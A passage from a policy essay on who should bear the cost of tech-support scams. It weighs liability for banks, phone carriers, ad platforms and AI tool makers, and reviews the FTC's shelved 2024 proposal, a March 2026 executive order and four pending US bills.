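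Banks reply that they become involved late. ABA Banking Journal's *House Republicans propose whole-of-ecosystem approach to combat fraud, scams* (2026) reports that Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee argue that scams begin long before a customer contacts the bank. They are right, and in a support scam most of the deception happens through the fake warning and the phone call. But this is a reason to make other companies responsible too, and a bank is still well placed to stop the payment even if it is the last to see it.

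Banks also warn that customers who expect refunds will be careless, and that everyone will pay for those refunds through higher fees. The British figures don't show more carelessness, since cases fell after the rule began. But they cover only half a year, and stricter checks by banks could have hidden some of it. Higher fees are a real cost, but spreading a $20,000 loss across thousands of customers does much less harm than leaving it with one retired nurse. A better objection is that liable banks will block more honest payments, especially by older customers. Any US rule would need to limit how long a bank can hold a payment and let the customer insist on making it after that.

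Phone companies face similar pressure. PBS's *As losses from scams surge, Congress asks telecoms to do more* quotes Representative David Schweikert and Senator Hassan, who told AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile that "too much of the burden of detection is falling on customers". Liability makes most sense for the few carriers that bring in most illegal calls, but it would do little to stop support scams that start with a pop-up.

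Search engines and social networks have less excuse when a fake support line pays them for an advert, because they know who paid and could check that an advertiser using Microsoft's name works for Microsoft. Under the EU's agreement, a platform that leaves fraudulent content up after someone has reported it can owe money to the bank that refunded the victim. This liability does not cover adverts that nobody reports in time.

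In 2024 the FTC proposed extending the Impersonation Rule to anyone who supplies goods or services knowing, or having reason to know, that impostors will use them. Legal Dive noted that this could have covered providers of AI tools as well as payment platforms. The FTC shelved the proposal that December (Federal Register, 2024). The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, questioned whether companies would have to police misuse, what that would cost and whether it would discourage new products. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to the "reason to know" standard, under which a company could be liable without knowing about the fraud.

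The industry's objection is strong for a general chatbot, since a scammer's request for a translation or grammar correction looks like anyone else's. A bank refund scheme would also do far more for today's victims than suing the chatbot's maker. The objection is weaker for a service that sells voice clones with no check beyond a tick box, because the risk is obvious and a check is fairly cheap. A sensible standard would base liability on whether the company ignored specific warnings, much as the telemarketing rule already does for payment processors. Nobody could enforce it against a gang running a free model on its own machines.

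### What Congress and the White House have done

At least 13 federal agencies work against scams, mostly independently of each other. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that none of the agencies it spoke to knew of a government-wide strategy. It had recommended in April 2025 that the FBI lead work on one.

An executive order of March 2026 told agencies to plan action against the foreign groups that run scam centres, and asked the Attorney General to propose a programme for returning seized money to victims. The October findings suggest that such a programme is much needed. But according to the same findings, cuts at the State Department ended a programme that trained police in Bangladesh to investigate cyberfraud, just as the country was becoming a centre for scams. The State Department told the committee that it has the tools it needs.

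Four bills show what Congress is considering:

- **National Strategy for Combating Scams Act.** It would require a coordinated federal plan. Senators from both parties introduced it in late 2025, according to a January hearing of the Senate Aging Committee (2026).
- **Scam Compound Accountability and Mobilization Act.** It would let the Treasury impose sanctions on scam compounds and the networks behind them. The Senate passed it in December 2025.
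- **STOP Payments Fraud Act.** It would give banks more freedom to hold funds when they suspect fraud.
- **Bank Fraud Technology Advancement Act.** It would pay for a trial of fraud-prevention technology at small banks.

The House committee's Republicans endorsed the last two in July 2026 (Orrick, 2026). In October, Hassan and Beyer were still urging Congress to pass a law requiring a unified strategy and a single place for victims to report losses and get help.

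Of the four bills, the one letting banks hold payments would probably help victims of support scams most. But banks would not have to hold a payment, and they would usually owe the customer nothing if they let it through. None of the bills would entitle someone in Fehler's position to a refund.
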